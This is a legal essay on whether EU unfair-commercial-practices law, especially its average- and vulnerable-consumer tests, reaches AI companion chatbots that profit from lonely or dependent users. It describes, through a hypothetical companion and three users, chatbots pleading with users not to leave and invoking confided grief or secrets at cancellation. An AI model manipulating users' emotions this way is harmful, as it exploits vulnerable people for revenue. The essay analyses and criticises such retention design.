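# The EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's vulnerable-consumer test and AI companion chatbots

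## How the Directive tests fairness, and how AI companions earn money

The *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005/29/EC, "the Directive") is the European Union's general law on how businesses may advertise and sell to consumers. It prohibits unfair commercial practices. Courts and authorities normally judge whether a practice is unfair by the likely reaction of an average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Article 5 sets a different benchmark in two situations. Under the targeted-group test, they judge a practice directed at a particular group by its effect on that group's average member. Under the vulnerable-group test, they judge a practice likely to sway only people who are particularly vulnerable to it by its effect on the average member of that vulnerable group, provided the trader could have foreseen this.

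AI companions are chatbots that companies design or market as a long-term friend, partner or confidant. Many users pay by subscription, so the company earns more the longer a user stays. Some users are lonely when they start, and others come to rely on the companion after months of talking to it. If a company uses loneliness or dependence to keep people paying, whether the Directive restrains it depends largely on whose reaction a court measures. That is hard to settle when the chatbot adapts to each user, because the practice is then slightly different for each of them.

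### What the Directive covers

The Directive governs dealings between traders and consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. A commercial practice is any act, omission, course of conduct or communication by a trader that is "directly connected with the promotion, sale or supply of a product". The European Union's consolidated text of 27 September 2026 counts digital services and digital content as products, so a chatbot subscription qualifies. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal to replace the Directive, explains that the present rules bind any trader that targets consumers in the EU, including traders established elsewhere.

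The rules apply before, during and after a transaction, which matters for companions because most of a user's contact with the product comes after sign-up. In guidance on the Directive, the European Commission (2016) gave the example of a telecoms company that the Italian competition authority fined for delaying customers' attempts to switch provider and preventing some from leaving. The Commission replaced that guidance in December 2021 with the notice now in use, the 2021 Guidance. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Directive authoritatively.

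The Directive protects consumers' economic interests. It does not affect contract law or EU and national rules on the health and safety aspects of products. If a companion worsened a user's depression, the Directive would apply only to the extent that the company's conduct also affected a decision about the product, such as whether to keep paying. The Commission's 2016 guidance cites the Court's ruling that member states may not adopt stricter rules within the Directive's field, even to protect consumers better. A national parliament that found the vulnerable-group test too narrow for companions therefore could not widen it, although it could legislate on health grounds.

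### From the blacklist to the general clause

Article 5 opens with the general prohibition and ends with the blacklist. It makes sense to check a practice in the opposite order, because the blacklist requires the least proof.

Annex I of the Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. It begins with falsehoods, such as falsely claiming to have signed a code of conduct or displaying a trust mark without authorisation. It also bans advertisements that directly exhort children to buy. EUbusiness explains that the average-consumer test does not apply to these practices. An authority need only show that the trader engaged in one of them.

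If nothing on the list fits, the next step is to check whether the practice is misleading. Article 6 covers false information, and presentation that is likely to deceive even if each fact is correct. Article 7 covers omitting information that a consumer needs and hiding a practice's commercial intent. Articles 8 and 9 cover aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence. Under all of these articles, the practice must also be likely to make the consumer take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken. A transactional decision is roughly a choice about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, including a choice to do nothing.

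A practice that passes all these checks can still be unfair under the general clause in Article 5(2). EUbusiness says the clause keeps the law current, because new practices may emerge that are unfair without being misleading or aggressive. AI companions could plausibly involve such practices, since a company can state its price honestly and threaten nobody while its chatbot pleads with the user every evening not to leave.

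### Two conditions, three possible yardsticks

Under the general clause, an authority must establish two conditions. First, the trader lacked professional diligence, meaning it fell short of the "special skill and care" towards consumers that can reasonably be expected of it, judged by honest market practice, good faith in its field, or both. Second, the practice caused material distortion, or was likely to. Material distortion means appreciably impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

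Neither condition is enough alone. A company may handle its customers carelessly without changing what any of them would buy, or it may win many customers by legitimate persuasion. The Directive's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose) allow incentives that influence behaviour without impairing informed choice. An authority need not wait for harm, because a likely distortion is enough, and Article 11 lets courts and authorities stop a practice without proof of actual loss, intention or negligence.

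Only the second condition refers to a particular person's reaction, so the group tests apply there. By default, that person is the average consumer whom the practice reaches. Where a practice is "directed to a particular group of consumers", the last part of Article 5(2)(b) uses the average member of that group instead. The recitals give children as the example.

Article 5(3) also has the court judge a practice "from the perspective of the average member" of a vulnerable group, even if the trader did not target that group. The practice must be likely to distort the behaviour "only of a clearly identifiable group of consumers" who are "particularly vulnerable to the ..." because of "their mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The distortion must also be one that "the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee". The provision's final sentence still allows ordinary advertising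 exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally.

Suppose a companion responds to a cancellation with a message about how lonely it will be. If the average consumer would find this odd and cancel anyway, the message distorts nothing under the average-consumer test and passes the general clause, however callous it may be. But if the average member of a vulnerable group would keep paying, the same message meets the second condition when judged by that group's reaction, even though the wording, the price and the company's duty of care are unchanged. An authority would still have to prove a lack of professional diligence, because Article 5(3) does not make selling to vulnerable people unlawful in itself. The test also considers the group's average member, who may be much less susceptible than the person who complained.

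The substitution may apply beyond the general clause, to misleading and aggressive practices as well. Articles 6 to 8, which cover those practices, mention only the average consumer, but Article 5(3) refers to "commercial practices" without limiting the term to one kind.

### How companions earn money

Replika, one of the longest-running companions, uses the subscription model. Luka, a San Francisco company, launched it in 2017. The directory page *Replika AI Companion*, checked on 3 December 2026, gives US list prices of $79.99 a year for the Plus plan and $89.99 for Max. The free plan covers around 100 messages, a short voice call and a few selfies, so a user can begin a relationship with the chatbot but can hardly continue it without paying. Plus removes the limit on chat and adds what the company calls full memory. A user who subscribes after confiding in the companion for a week is therefore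 paying partly for it to keep remembering what they said.

Replika also charges for romantic features. Its help page lists the benefits of a paid subscription, which include setting the relationship status to "Romantic Partner" and receiving unblurred messages and photos, including romantic selfies. The word "unblurred" suggests that non-paying users can receive such pictures blurred. Subscribers also earn coins and gems as they level up. In its App Store description, which carries an 18+ rating, Replika advertises round-the-clock availability and a companion that "checks in when it matters, not just when you open the app". It also promises to nudge users towards reconnecting with a friend or taking a walk. Features that bring people back to an app are thus not always against their interests, and the law has to distinguish those that are from those that aren't.

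Character.AI, where users talk to a large range of invented characters, relies more on free use. The directory page *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, with ratings checked in November 2026, lists free, unlimited messaging and paid plans from $4.99 a month. Its summary of 500 App Store reviews from October records complaints about frequent advertisements that interrupt chats. Advertising gives a company a reason to prolong conversations even with people who never pay. According to Sacra's investor analysis, *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, Character.AI lets anyone start for free and then converts its heaviest users into subscribers to c.ai+, at $9.99 a month. Sacra contrasts this with Replika, which it calls subscription-only. Replika's December listing includes a free plan, which suggests that the difference is now one of degree.

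Smaller apps combine several methods. The App Store listing for *AI Chat Girlfriend* offers weekly, monthly and yearly subscriptions, as well as packs of coins. One weekly plan costs $9.99 and one yearly plan $59.99. Someone who let the weekly plan renew for a year would pay about $519, more than eight times the yearly price. An app like this earns most from people who neither commit to a year nor cancel. Coins turn one monthly spending decision into many small ones, which a user may make in the middle of an emotional conversation.

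These arrangements are common. Streaming services and games also sell subscriptions, and games sell coins. But a companion is a product that talks with the user while they decide whether to upgrade or leave. The company can design features or train the chatbot to keep users talking, subscribed or spending, a practice called retention design, and users may experience the result as affection.

### The law in December 2026

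The Directive is in force, and each of the 27 member states has written it into its own statutes, which national courts and authorities enforce. The European Commission lists two amending directives. One has applied since May 2022, and the other, on environmental claims and related matters, since 27 September 2026. The grounds of vulnerability in Article 5(3) have not changed since 2005.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to repeal the Directive and replace it with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. The Commission says it has carried over the substance of the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the Annex I list. The proposal also adds rules on matters such as manipulative interfaces ("dark patterns"), unfair personalisation and addictive design. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing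 the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, call the Act's name a misnomer because the proposal reaches well beyond digital markets. They also leave open whether it can deliver a high level of protection when AI agents are involved.

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the proposed Article 5(3) keeps age and credulity, replaces "mental or physical infirmity" with "disability", and adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". The added words come from the current rules on aggressive practices, where they describe something a trader exploits. In Article 5(3), they would help define who counts as vulnerable.

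The changes would also affect how companions earn money. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, traders would have to show the real-money value of items priced in a virtual currency that users pay for. If they direct a product at minors or know that minors use it, they would also have to switch such currencies off by default for minors. Any breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, without having to meet the two conditions of the general clause. The Commission could itself investigate widespread infringements across the Union and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

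All this is still a proposal. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have not yet taken positions and may change any of it. The regulation would apply 12 months after entering into force, so even if it were adopted immediately, it would not apply before December 2027. Until then, the Directive determines whether a companion's conduct is unfair.

### A hypothetical companion and three users

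A hypothetical AI companion costs 20 euros a month, close to the $19.99 monthly plan in the *AI Chat Girlfriend* listing. It uses details from past conversations in its replies. When a user says goodnight, it sends a distressed message asking them to stay a little longer. When a user starts to cancel, it sends a more forceful version of that message, which may mention something the user once confided. The company states the price clearly, and the cancellation button works.

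User A is a 68-year-old man whose wife had recently died when he signed up, and he may well have mentioned her death in his first conversation. Article 5(3) lists age as a ground of vulnerability, but not bereavement. The proposed wording about misfortune seems to fit him more closely.

User B is 34. At sign-up, B was not lonely, and nothing set B apart from the average consumer. Over months of daily use, B became dependent on the companion and now struggles to cut down. If B is now vulnerable, the product contributed to that vulnerability.

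User C is 15. C's case seems the easiest of the three because age is a listed ground of vulnerability in both the present and the proposed text. If the app is rated adults-only, however, the company could argue that it did not expect users of that age. If an advertisement for the app directly urged C to buy a subscription, Annex I would prohibit it regardless of what the average 15-year-old would have done.

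## When a conversation is a commercial practice and staying is a transactional decision

The age, grief or dependence of users A, B and C matters only after an authority has established that the company's conduct is a commercial practice and that what it was likely to make users do is a transactional decision. Both points are clear when a shop advertises a television, but they can be in doubt with a companion chatbot, because the company's conduct consists largely of the chatbot's conversation and the user's response is often just to keep talking.

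### Whether the chatbot's words are the product

Under Article 2(d) of the Directive, a commercial practice requires conduct or communication, a trader responsible for it, and a direct connection with promoting, selling or supplying a product. A chatbot's messages easily meet the first two requirements. A chatbot is not a legal person, so the trader is the company that trains and runs it. The company built the system that generates the messages, and Article 2(d) does not require an employee to have written or approved them.

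The direct connection is harder to establish. Suppose A's companion remembers that Thursday is the anniversary of his wife's death and asks how he is coping. He pays 20 euros a month for this. The company could argue that the message promotes and sells nothing, because A has already bought affection and the message only delivers it. If every kind sentence were a commercial practice, consumer authorities would be reviewing dialogue, as if they could act against a novelist for an ending that made readers want the sequel. Whether the affection is as good as the company promised is a matter for contract law, which the Directive does not affect. The word "directly" must also exclude some practices. The European Commission's 2016 guidance gives the example of a trader who buys goods from a consumer, which normally falls outside the Directive because the trader supplies nothing.

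But the definition includes supply as well as promotion and sale, and supply continues after the user has paid. Recital 13 mentions unfair practices that occur while a contract is being performed. National authorities have long applied the Directive to debt collection, which happens well after the sale. In 2017, the Court of Justice confirmed in *Gelvora* (C-357/16) that the Directive can cover even an agency that has bought the debt from the original lender.

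Another example in the 2016 guidance is closer to a chatbot. A dealer who offers consumers a professional valuation of their gold before buying it may be providing a service, and the Commission considered that the Directive then prohibits the dealer from misleading them about the gold's value. On that view, the Directive can cover a service that consists of words. The comparison is imperfect, since the dealer profits from a low valuation in a second transaction, the purchase of the gold. But a companion company also seeks a second transaction whenever a subscription comes up for renewal.

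A user's payment for a conversation does not exempt it from the Directive, but not every line is necessarily a commercial practice. The definition includes a "course of conduct", so patterns matter as well as single sentences. If a company trains or instructs its chatbot to express distress whenever a user tries to leave, that policy is something the company does in supplying the service, and each distressed message is an instance of it. A tender remark that the chatbot would have made whatever the user was about to do looks much more like the product itself.

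The DSA Observatory (2026) proposed widening the definition to "digital commercial practices" rather than relying on interpretation. The new definition would capture all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online. That would settle the argument about companions, but it would also treat A's Thursday message and a sales pitch alike at this first stage.

### Sales talk, goodbyes, advertisements and ordinary warmth

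An upgrade offer is a commercial practice whoever appears to be making it. If a companion tells a user that it would love to send a photo but that photos are for subscribers, the company is promoting a product. The companion's voice matters when deciding whether the practice is misleading. Under Article 7(2), a practice is misleading if the trader doesn't identify its commercial intent, the context doesn't make that intent apparent, and the omission is likely to affect a transactional decision. Annex I also bans traders from falsely creating the impression that they are not acting for business purposes. A company might reply that everyone knows a business runs the companion and that the price is on the button. That is a good answer for a pop-up with a price on it, but a weaker one if the companion has spent the previous ten messages hinting that it wants to be closer to the user.

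A plea at the moment of cancellation is nearly as clear. The Italian authority fined a telecoms company for obstructing customers who were trying to leave, and the plea is a similar obstacle, though an emotional one. The goodnight message is less clear, because the user is neither buying nor cancelling anything. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in experiments that such messages prolong conversations, but an effect on behaviour does not by itself make a message commercial. The commercial connection has to come from the company's role in supplying the service, and it is strongest where the company designed the chatbot to resist goodbyes.

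A chatbot may plead with a departing user without the company having designed it to, because a language model trained on human writing may imitate lovers in fiction. The Directive does not require intention, so this is not a complete defence. Article 2(d) also includes omissions in its definition of a commercial practice. A company that learns from complaints or its own testing that the chatbot does this, and does nothing, can hardly maintain that the behaviour is unconnected to how it supplies the service.

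Advertising inside an intimate chat raises a different difficulty, because the advertised product usually belongs to a third party. In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) argues that users of companions reasonably understand themselves to be in a relationship, not a market, so promotional content that passes for ordinary conversation distorts the whole exchange. He would prohibit such content wherever it is undisclosed. He accepts that the economic damage from such advertising is likely to look trivial in isolation, but he is concerned about its scale and its spread to services that people already pay for.

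The issue now extends beyond apps sold as companions. In January 2026, OpenAI decided to put ads on ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, writes that more than 100 million Europeans use ChatGPT and that surveys suggest a significant share rely on it for emotional support, mental health questions or relationship advice. He argues that advertising rewards a company for making users dependent and for drawing out intimate details. Dependence makes it harder for users to switch to a competitor, and the details make the ads more valuable. He recommends restricting ads on AI products used for emotional or therapeutic purposes.

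Under present law, a paid recommendation is clearly a commercial practice of the advertiser, but it is less clear that it is also one of the companion company. In *RLvS* (C-391/12), decided in 2013, a free German newspaper had printed sponsored articles without the label that national law required. The Court held that publishing them was not in itself a commercial practice of the publisher, since promoting other firms' products was unlikely to distort readers' decisions about whether to pick up the paper. A companion company could cite this case, but its chatbot may base a recommendation on what the user has confided, whereas a newspaper prints the same article for everybody. A company paid to tailor recommendations in this way seems to be acting on the advertiser's behalf, which would make it a trader under Article 2(b).

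An undisclosed advertisement of this kind would probably be a misleading omission if it was likely to affect what the average consumer bought. Figueroa would then get part of what he wants, though not an outright ban. Annex I does ban paid promotion disguised as editorial content in the media, without requiring proof of an effect, but a private chat is not obviously editorial content or part of the media.

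According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would prohibit advertising based on profiling if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, or uses special categories of data, which under data protection law include information about health and sex life. An advertisement that drew on a user's account of their depression should therefore be unlawful, but one that drew on loneliness might not be, unless loneliness counts as health information. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, Article 12 does not contain this ban.

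A separate rule would apply if the companion could buy things for the user. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes Article 26(4)(b), under which an AI agent whose provider is paid for proposing a contract must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if the consumer has chosen to let the agent act alone. A companion that offered to order flowers from a florist who pays commission would have to disclose the commission and get the user's confirmation before ordering. The rule would not apply to a companion that could only recommend the florist, because it covers only software that can take actions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts.

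Ordinary warmth unconnected to a sale is the easiest case to exclude. A companion that asks about a user's day, when it is making no offer and the user shows no sign of leaving, is delivering the service. Even if a court counted this as a commercial practice because it forms part of supply, an authority would still have to identify a transactional decision that it distorted, and there would usually be none. By contrast, a company that advertises that its companion will always remember the user is promoting the product, and it must be able to keep that promise.

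### Conduct towards a single customer

The Court of Justice decided in 2015 that conduct does not have to be repeated to be a "practice". This matters for companion chatbots because a companion's most effective message may be one that no other user receives. In the case, *UPC Magyarország* (C-388/13), a Hungarian cable company gave a subscriber the wrong end date for the period covered by his last bill. He relied on it when choosing when to cancel, and then received a demand for another 5,243 forints, about 18 euros. The consumer authority fined the company 25,000 forints.

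UPC argued that one clerical mistake towards one customer could not be a commercial practice. Advocate General Nils Wahl, who advised the Court, also doubted that the Directive applied to an isolated error. The Court disagreed. It found nothing in the Directive's definitions to suggest that conduct must be repeated or affect more than one consumer. It also found no threshold of frequency or numbers from which a trader could tell when the rules applied. The Court considered it irrelevant that the mistake was unintentional or that the subscriber could have worked out the correct date himself.

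The Court reasoned in part that, if a single case were not enough, a consumer would have to prove that the same company had harmed other people too, which is extremely difficult. It would be even harder with private chatbot conversations, because B cannot see what the companion writes to anyone else. Under *UPC Magyarország*, a single cancellation message built around something B once confided can be a commercial practice even if the companion never generates it again.

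The case concerned false information, and a chatbot's plea to stay may contain no false statement. However, the Court based its answer on the general definition of a commercial practice, so it should hold for other kinds of unfairness. Even when only one person is subjected to a practice, the judgment still requires a court to assess unfairness by how an average person would have reacted, rather than by how that customer did.

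### From buying a product to continuing to use it

Article 2(k) defines a transactional decision to include decisions about buying, paying for or keeping a product and about exercising a contractual right relating to it, "whether the consumer decides to act or to refrain from acting". Much of this definition fits subscriptions, since keeping one is a way of retaining a product and cancelling one is the exercise of a contractual right.

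The Court read "transactional decision" broadly in *Trento Sviluppo* (C-281/12), decided in December 2013. A leaflet for a promotion at Italian Coop supermarkets advertised reductions of up to 50%. A shopper who went to the Trento store for a laptop in the promotion found it wasn't available and complained to the competition authority, which fined the companies involved. The Court held that a transactional decision includes any decision directly related to the decision whether to buy, in particular the decision to enter the shop. A misleading leaflet can therefore break the law by leading people to enter a shop, even if they buy nothing.

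The Commission went further in the 2021 Guidance. Its examples of transactional decisions include spending more time on an online booking process, deciding not to switch to another provider, clicking on a link, and continuing to use a service by browsing or scrolling. It also describes capturing consumers' attention as a commercial practice that can lead to such decisions. On this view, a person who scrolls through a social media feed for another ten minutes has taken a transactional decision, even if they never pay anything.

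The Commission's reading goes some way beyond *Trento Sviluppo*. The Court could call entering a shop directly related to buying something there because one is a step towards the other, but scrolling may not lead to any such decision. The Commission's reading has a reasonable economic basis, because the operator of a free service earns money from the attention and data that users supply by staying. But the 2021 Guidance is not binding, and a company could ask a court to take the narrower view that continued use counts only when it leads towards a purchase, a payment or a contractual choice.

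### Renewing, cancelling, buying extras and talking longer

Renewal is a transactional decision on any reading, because it involves paying for and retaining a product. Automatic renewal changes little, because a decision not to act also counts. If B opens the cancellation page, reads the companion's message and closes the app, B has decided not to exercise a contractual right and is charged another 20 euros.

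The position is less clear if B never reaches the cancellation page. After months of affectionate goodnights, cancelling may not even occur to B. The company could argue that B made no decision because B never considered the question, but that seems too literal for a test that expressly includes inaction, and it would favour the company whose retention design worked best. An authority would still have a stronger case if it could identify a point at which a choice arose, such as a renewal notice or the end of a trial.

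Extras are simple in principle because each coin pack or paid photo is a purchase. The amounts can be large. Figueroa cites a widely reported case of a husband who had spent $10,000 in an app on a virtual girlfriend by the time his wife found out. Where an app uses coins, the user decides twice, once when buying the coins and again when spending them. The definition of a transactional decision includes how and on what terms a person pays, and a user who spends coins on a photo in the middle of an emotional conversation is paying for the photo. A company might still argue that only buying the coins counts, because real money changes hands only then.

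Whether talking longer on a free plan counts as a transactional decision depends on how the plan earns money. On Character.AI, each extra half hour of free chat can mean more advertisements, which fits the 2021 Guidance closely. On Replika's capped free plan, a user who keeps talking because of the chatbot's plea uses up the allowance and must then subscribe or stop. This is the nearest equivalent to the decision to enter the shop in *Trento Sviluppo*, and a court could accept it as a transactional decision without adopting the Commission's wider reading.

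If there are no advertisements and no limit, the user gives up only time and whatever they disclose about themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Fairness Act put the consumer harm that the measures could prevent at €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. Counting lost time as harm weakens the argument that free use is entirely outside consumers' economic interests, but it doesn't make spending time a transactional decision under the present Directive.

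The paying subscriber is the harder case. When the hypothetical companion persuades B to stay for another half hour at midnight, B pays nothing extra because the subscription is a flat fee. The company loses a little because it has to pay for the computing, but it gains a stronger habit in B, which may make B more likely to renew in the following months. Under a narrow reading of "transactional decision", an authority would have to connect the midnight messages to those renewals, which is plausible for a pattern lasting several months but very difficult for any single night.

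### What Article 3(3) of the proposal would change

The Digital Fairness Act would remove the need for that connection. According to Sibony and colleagues, Article 3(3) of the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. They present this as one of several places where the draft consolidates interpretations of the Directive that have emerged over the years. The clarification also fits the official reasons for the proposal, which include turning the 2021 Guidance into binding rules, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

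Under Article 3(3), B's decision to continue the midnight conversation for half an hour would itself be a transactional decision, so the authority would not need to link it to a renewal, an advertisement or a message limit. It would still have to establish material distortion and a lack of professional diligence. Those conditions would matter more than they do now, because almost everything enjoyable about a digital service encourages people to continue using it, including a good film on a streaming service or a companion that is good company. All of those decisions to continue would count as transactional, leaving the other conditions to separate fair practices from unfair ones.

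The proposed Digital Fairness Act would also cover some prolonged use through its rules on addictive design. An authority that proved a breach of those rules would not need the general clause. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a separate Commission proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

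Until the Act applies, both sides can cite Article 3(3) in arguments about the Directive. A company might argue that the legislature would not need to add the rule if it were already law. An authority could answer that the Commission published the same reading in 2021 and that legislators often write down what the law already means. The authority's position seems stronger where continued use exposes people to advertising or leads them to a paywall, because *Trento Sviluppo* and the wording of Article 2(k) already support most of its argument. For a flat-fee subscriber who stays up talking at no extra charge, the authority would have little to rely on except the Guidance, which courts do not have to follow.

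## The average consumer as a benchmark for one-to-one persuasion

Suppose B tries to cancel and the companion replies by bringing up something B once confided. Unless one of the group tests applies, a court using the general clause asks what an average consumer would have done, not whether the message changed B's mind. The Court of Justice developed this benchmark largely in cases about labels and advertisements, where every customer saw the same thing.

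### Six-grain eggs

The standard wording comes from the Court of Justice's judgment in *Gut Springenheide GmbH, Rudolf Tusky and Oberkreisdirektor des Kreises Steinfurt* (1998) (C-210/96). A German company sold packs of eggs labelled "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs" and enclosed a slip praising the feed's effect on the eggs. The six cereals made up 60% of the feed mix. The local food authority ordered the company to remove the label and the slip, and fined its director. A German appeal court agreed that the label and slip would mislead a significant proportion of consumers into thinking the hens ate only the six cereals. The company objected that the court had no expert evidence of this.

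Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether judges had to find out what buyers actually expected, by survey if necessary, or could rely on a legal concept of the purchaser. The Court replied that judges should ask what a "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" average consumer would presumably expect. It had decided its own earlier cases that way, without polls or expert reports, and thought national courts should generally be able to do the same. A court that found this particularly difficult could still commission a poll or an expert report as guidance. It would then decide under national law what percentage of misled consumers was large enough to justify a ban.

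### A judge's norm

Recital 18 of the Directive adopts the average consumer as its benchmark and adds that courts must take social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. It states that the test is not statistical. National courts and authorities must use their own judgment, guided by the Court of Justice's case law, to determine how the average consumer would typically react in a given case.

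If a survey found that 60% of adults misread a subscription price, a judge could treat the result as evidence but would not have to conclude that the average consumer misreads it, because the judge also has to decide how much care the law may fairly expect of people. The case comment *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) therefore argues that the benchmark should not become an approximation of real behaviour, even with the help of behavioural science or AI. On this view, judges who apply the benchmark decide how much protection consumers ought to have.

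The average-consumer standard demands less of consumers than it seems to. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* traces it to cases in which the Court weighed the risk of misleading consumers against the free movement of goods. In his view, the word "reasonably" in "reasonably observant" only excludes consumers so careless that protecting them would be disproportionate, and does not require consumers to be perfectly or even particularly observant.

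### Compass Banca

Emiliou wrote his opinion for *Compass Banca SpA contre Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato* (2024) (C-646/22), the first case in which a national court asked the Court of Justice whether the average consumer has the mental habits of real people. Between January 2015 and July 2018, an Italian bank offered personal loans together with insurance against events not necessarily linked to the loan, such as illness. The insurance was optional, but customers signed both contracts at the same time.

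The Italian competition authority thought this presentation led borrowers to believe they could not have the loan without the policy. It wanted the bank to leave seven days between the two signatures. The bank refused, arguing that the measure was disproportionate and did not bind all its competitors. It offered instead to ask customers after seven days whether they wanted to keep the policy, and to pay that week's premium itself. The authority rejected the offer, found the practice aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million.

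On appeal, Italy's Council of State asked whether the average consumer was the perfectly rational actor of classical economics. As an alternative, it put forward bounded rationality, the theory that people have limited attention and memory and often decide without all the information they need. It was particularly concerned with framing, in which the way a trader presents a choice changes what people choose.

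The Court accepted that working out how the average consumer would react involves realistic considerations as well as theory. It explained that a "well-informed" consumer knows what anyone can be presumed to know, but the trader has to supply the details of the particular transaction. An "observant and circumspect" consumer can still have cognitive biases. A court may take a bias into account if it is established that the bias is likely to affect a reasonably careful person strongly enough to materially distort their behaviour.

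But the Court did not change its definition of the average consumer. It also refused to assume that a practice distorts behaviour whenever it might trigger a bias. The effect must be "duly established" in the specific situation. Offering a loan and insurance together was therefore not always unfair. The joint offer was not in itself pressure, even if it created a framing bias, but it could still be misleading. The Court left that decision to the Italian judges. It held that an authority that has established unfairness may impose a cooling-off period if no equally effective measure would restrict the trader less. An authority could perhaps use the same power to make a companion company keep its chatbot silent while a user cancels.

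In *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) call the judgment a cautious update and consider its threshold of proof rather high. They also note that the Court did not respond to the Italian court's suggestion that growing cognitive influence in modern markets requires stronger protection.

The most useful passage for companions is in Emiliou's opinion, where he wrote that the average consumer may be unable to make a rational, informed decision about a product that people tend to buy compulsively or under emotional stress. The Court endorsed the substance of the surrounding passage but did not repeat this example. Leaving a companion after months of intimate conversation may well be stressful, even for people who are otherwise careful with money. The Court also referred to "constraints, such as cognitive biases", which leaves room for others, possibly including attachment.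 *Who is the average consumer?* notes that personal interactions, as well as cognitive capacity, shape choices.

An authority may try to prove that a companion's plea would sway an average user, even though the Directive protects vulnerable groups separately. Compass Banca argued that this separate protection means the average consumer must always be capable of acting rationally, and a chatbot company might similarly argue that only the vulnerable-group test protects emotionally susceptible people. Emiliou disagreed with Compass Banca, writing that extra protection for some consumers does not imply that the legislature thought everyone else invulnerable. The authority would still need evidence about that plea in that situation, since general research on persuasion would not be enough.

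### The argument that the test fails for personalised chatbots

Even a realistic average consumer may be the wrong measure for a message written for one person. The argument runs as follows:

1. Under the average-consumer test, a court takes a practice that many people meet in the same form and asks how a typical person would react to it.
2. A companion adapts its words to one user.
3. A typical user, with a different history, would have received different words.
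4. A court that asks how a typical user would react to this user's words is therefore describing an event that never happens.
5. So the test cannot determine whether those words were unfair.

Premise 1 describes the leading cases well. Every buyer of the eggs saw the same label, and Compass Banca offered its borrowers the same combination of contracts. But the Directive does not require this uniformity. The Court of Justice applied it to a wrong date given to one subscriber in *UPC Magyarország*, and Annex I bans salespeople from ignoring a householder's request to leave. In *Orange Polska* (C-628/17), the Court considered a courier who might tell a customer that delaying signature would mean worse terms. Although a courier can choose different words for each customer, the Court still asked whether such conduct would inconvenience an average consumer or confuse their thinking. The Directive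 has always covered one-to-one selling, although a courier's warning means much the same to anyone who hears it.

How far premise 2 holds depends on the message. The hypothetical companion's goodnight plea may be nearly identical for every user apart from the name, in which case a court can treat it like the egg label. The cancellation message is more individual. Its content may adapt, for example by mentioning A's late wife, and so may its manner, if the system has learned from months of replies that B gives in to guilt but not to flattery.

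This difference matters for premise 3, which assumes that the average consumer has a separate history with the companion. The average consumer is a legal fiction whose circumstances the court supplies. *Compass Banca* requires courts to consider the specific situation, and the Italian court had listed features of the borrowers' position, including their need for money and the short time they had to decide. A judge could imagine an average widower who had told a companion about his wife's death and then received the same message as A. The judge would carry over the facts of the conversation but not A's temperament.

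That works for what a message says but much less well for how it says it. The Court holds that the benchmark is objective and does not depend on what the person concerned actually knew. A judge who gave the imaginary consumer all of B's traits would just be asking how B reacted. The judge must therefore leave out B's unusual sensitivity to guilt, and an average person who received the same message might be unmoved and cancel. So the more closely a chatbot tailors its words to one user's peculiarities, the less those words would affect anyone else, and the more easily the company passes the test.

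Premise 4 is true but not damaging on its own, because courts applying this benchmark always imagine events. Even in a case about egg labels, the average consumer's purchase is hypothetical. Personalisation does, however, weaken the evidence available to courts. A court unsure about an egg label can commission a survey of a thousand shoppers. A survey that showed B's cancellation message to a thousand strangers would measure how people respond to words written for someone else. Few of them would probably be moved, and the company would cite the survey in its defence.

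The conclusion in point 5 is therefore too strong. A court can apply the test to individually tailored words and reach an answer, but that answer will tend to favour the company in cases where the tailoring works best.

### Treating the shared design as the practice

An authority can avoid much of this difficulty by challenging the company's design, which all users have in common, and treating B's message as one example of it. The design might be an instruction to persuade departing users to stay by using whatever they have confided, or a training objective that rewards the model for keeping each user subscribed. Either would be a "course of conduct" and so could count as a commercial practice in its own right.

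The court would then imagine an average user receiving the message the system would write for that user. Differences in wording between users would no longer undermine the comparison, because varying the words is part of the practice.

In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) recommend that courts consider a trader's design choices when assessing professional diligence. They call this "fairness by design" and prefer it as a principle of interpretation because they doubt that a vague free-standing duty could be enforced. Their proposal concerns the diligence condition, not material distortion, but if a company failed to take proper care when it designed the cancellation sequence, it makes sense to measure the effect of that sequence too.

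This approach makes the evidence more useful. The company may have tested the feature by withholding it from some users, and the comparison would show whether those who received tailored messages cancelled less often. As a remedy, an order to change the design would also protect every user, unlike an order against a single sentence, which would protect almost nobody. The Italian authority similarly challenged Compass Banca's sales procedure as a whole.

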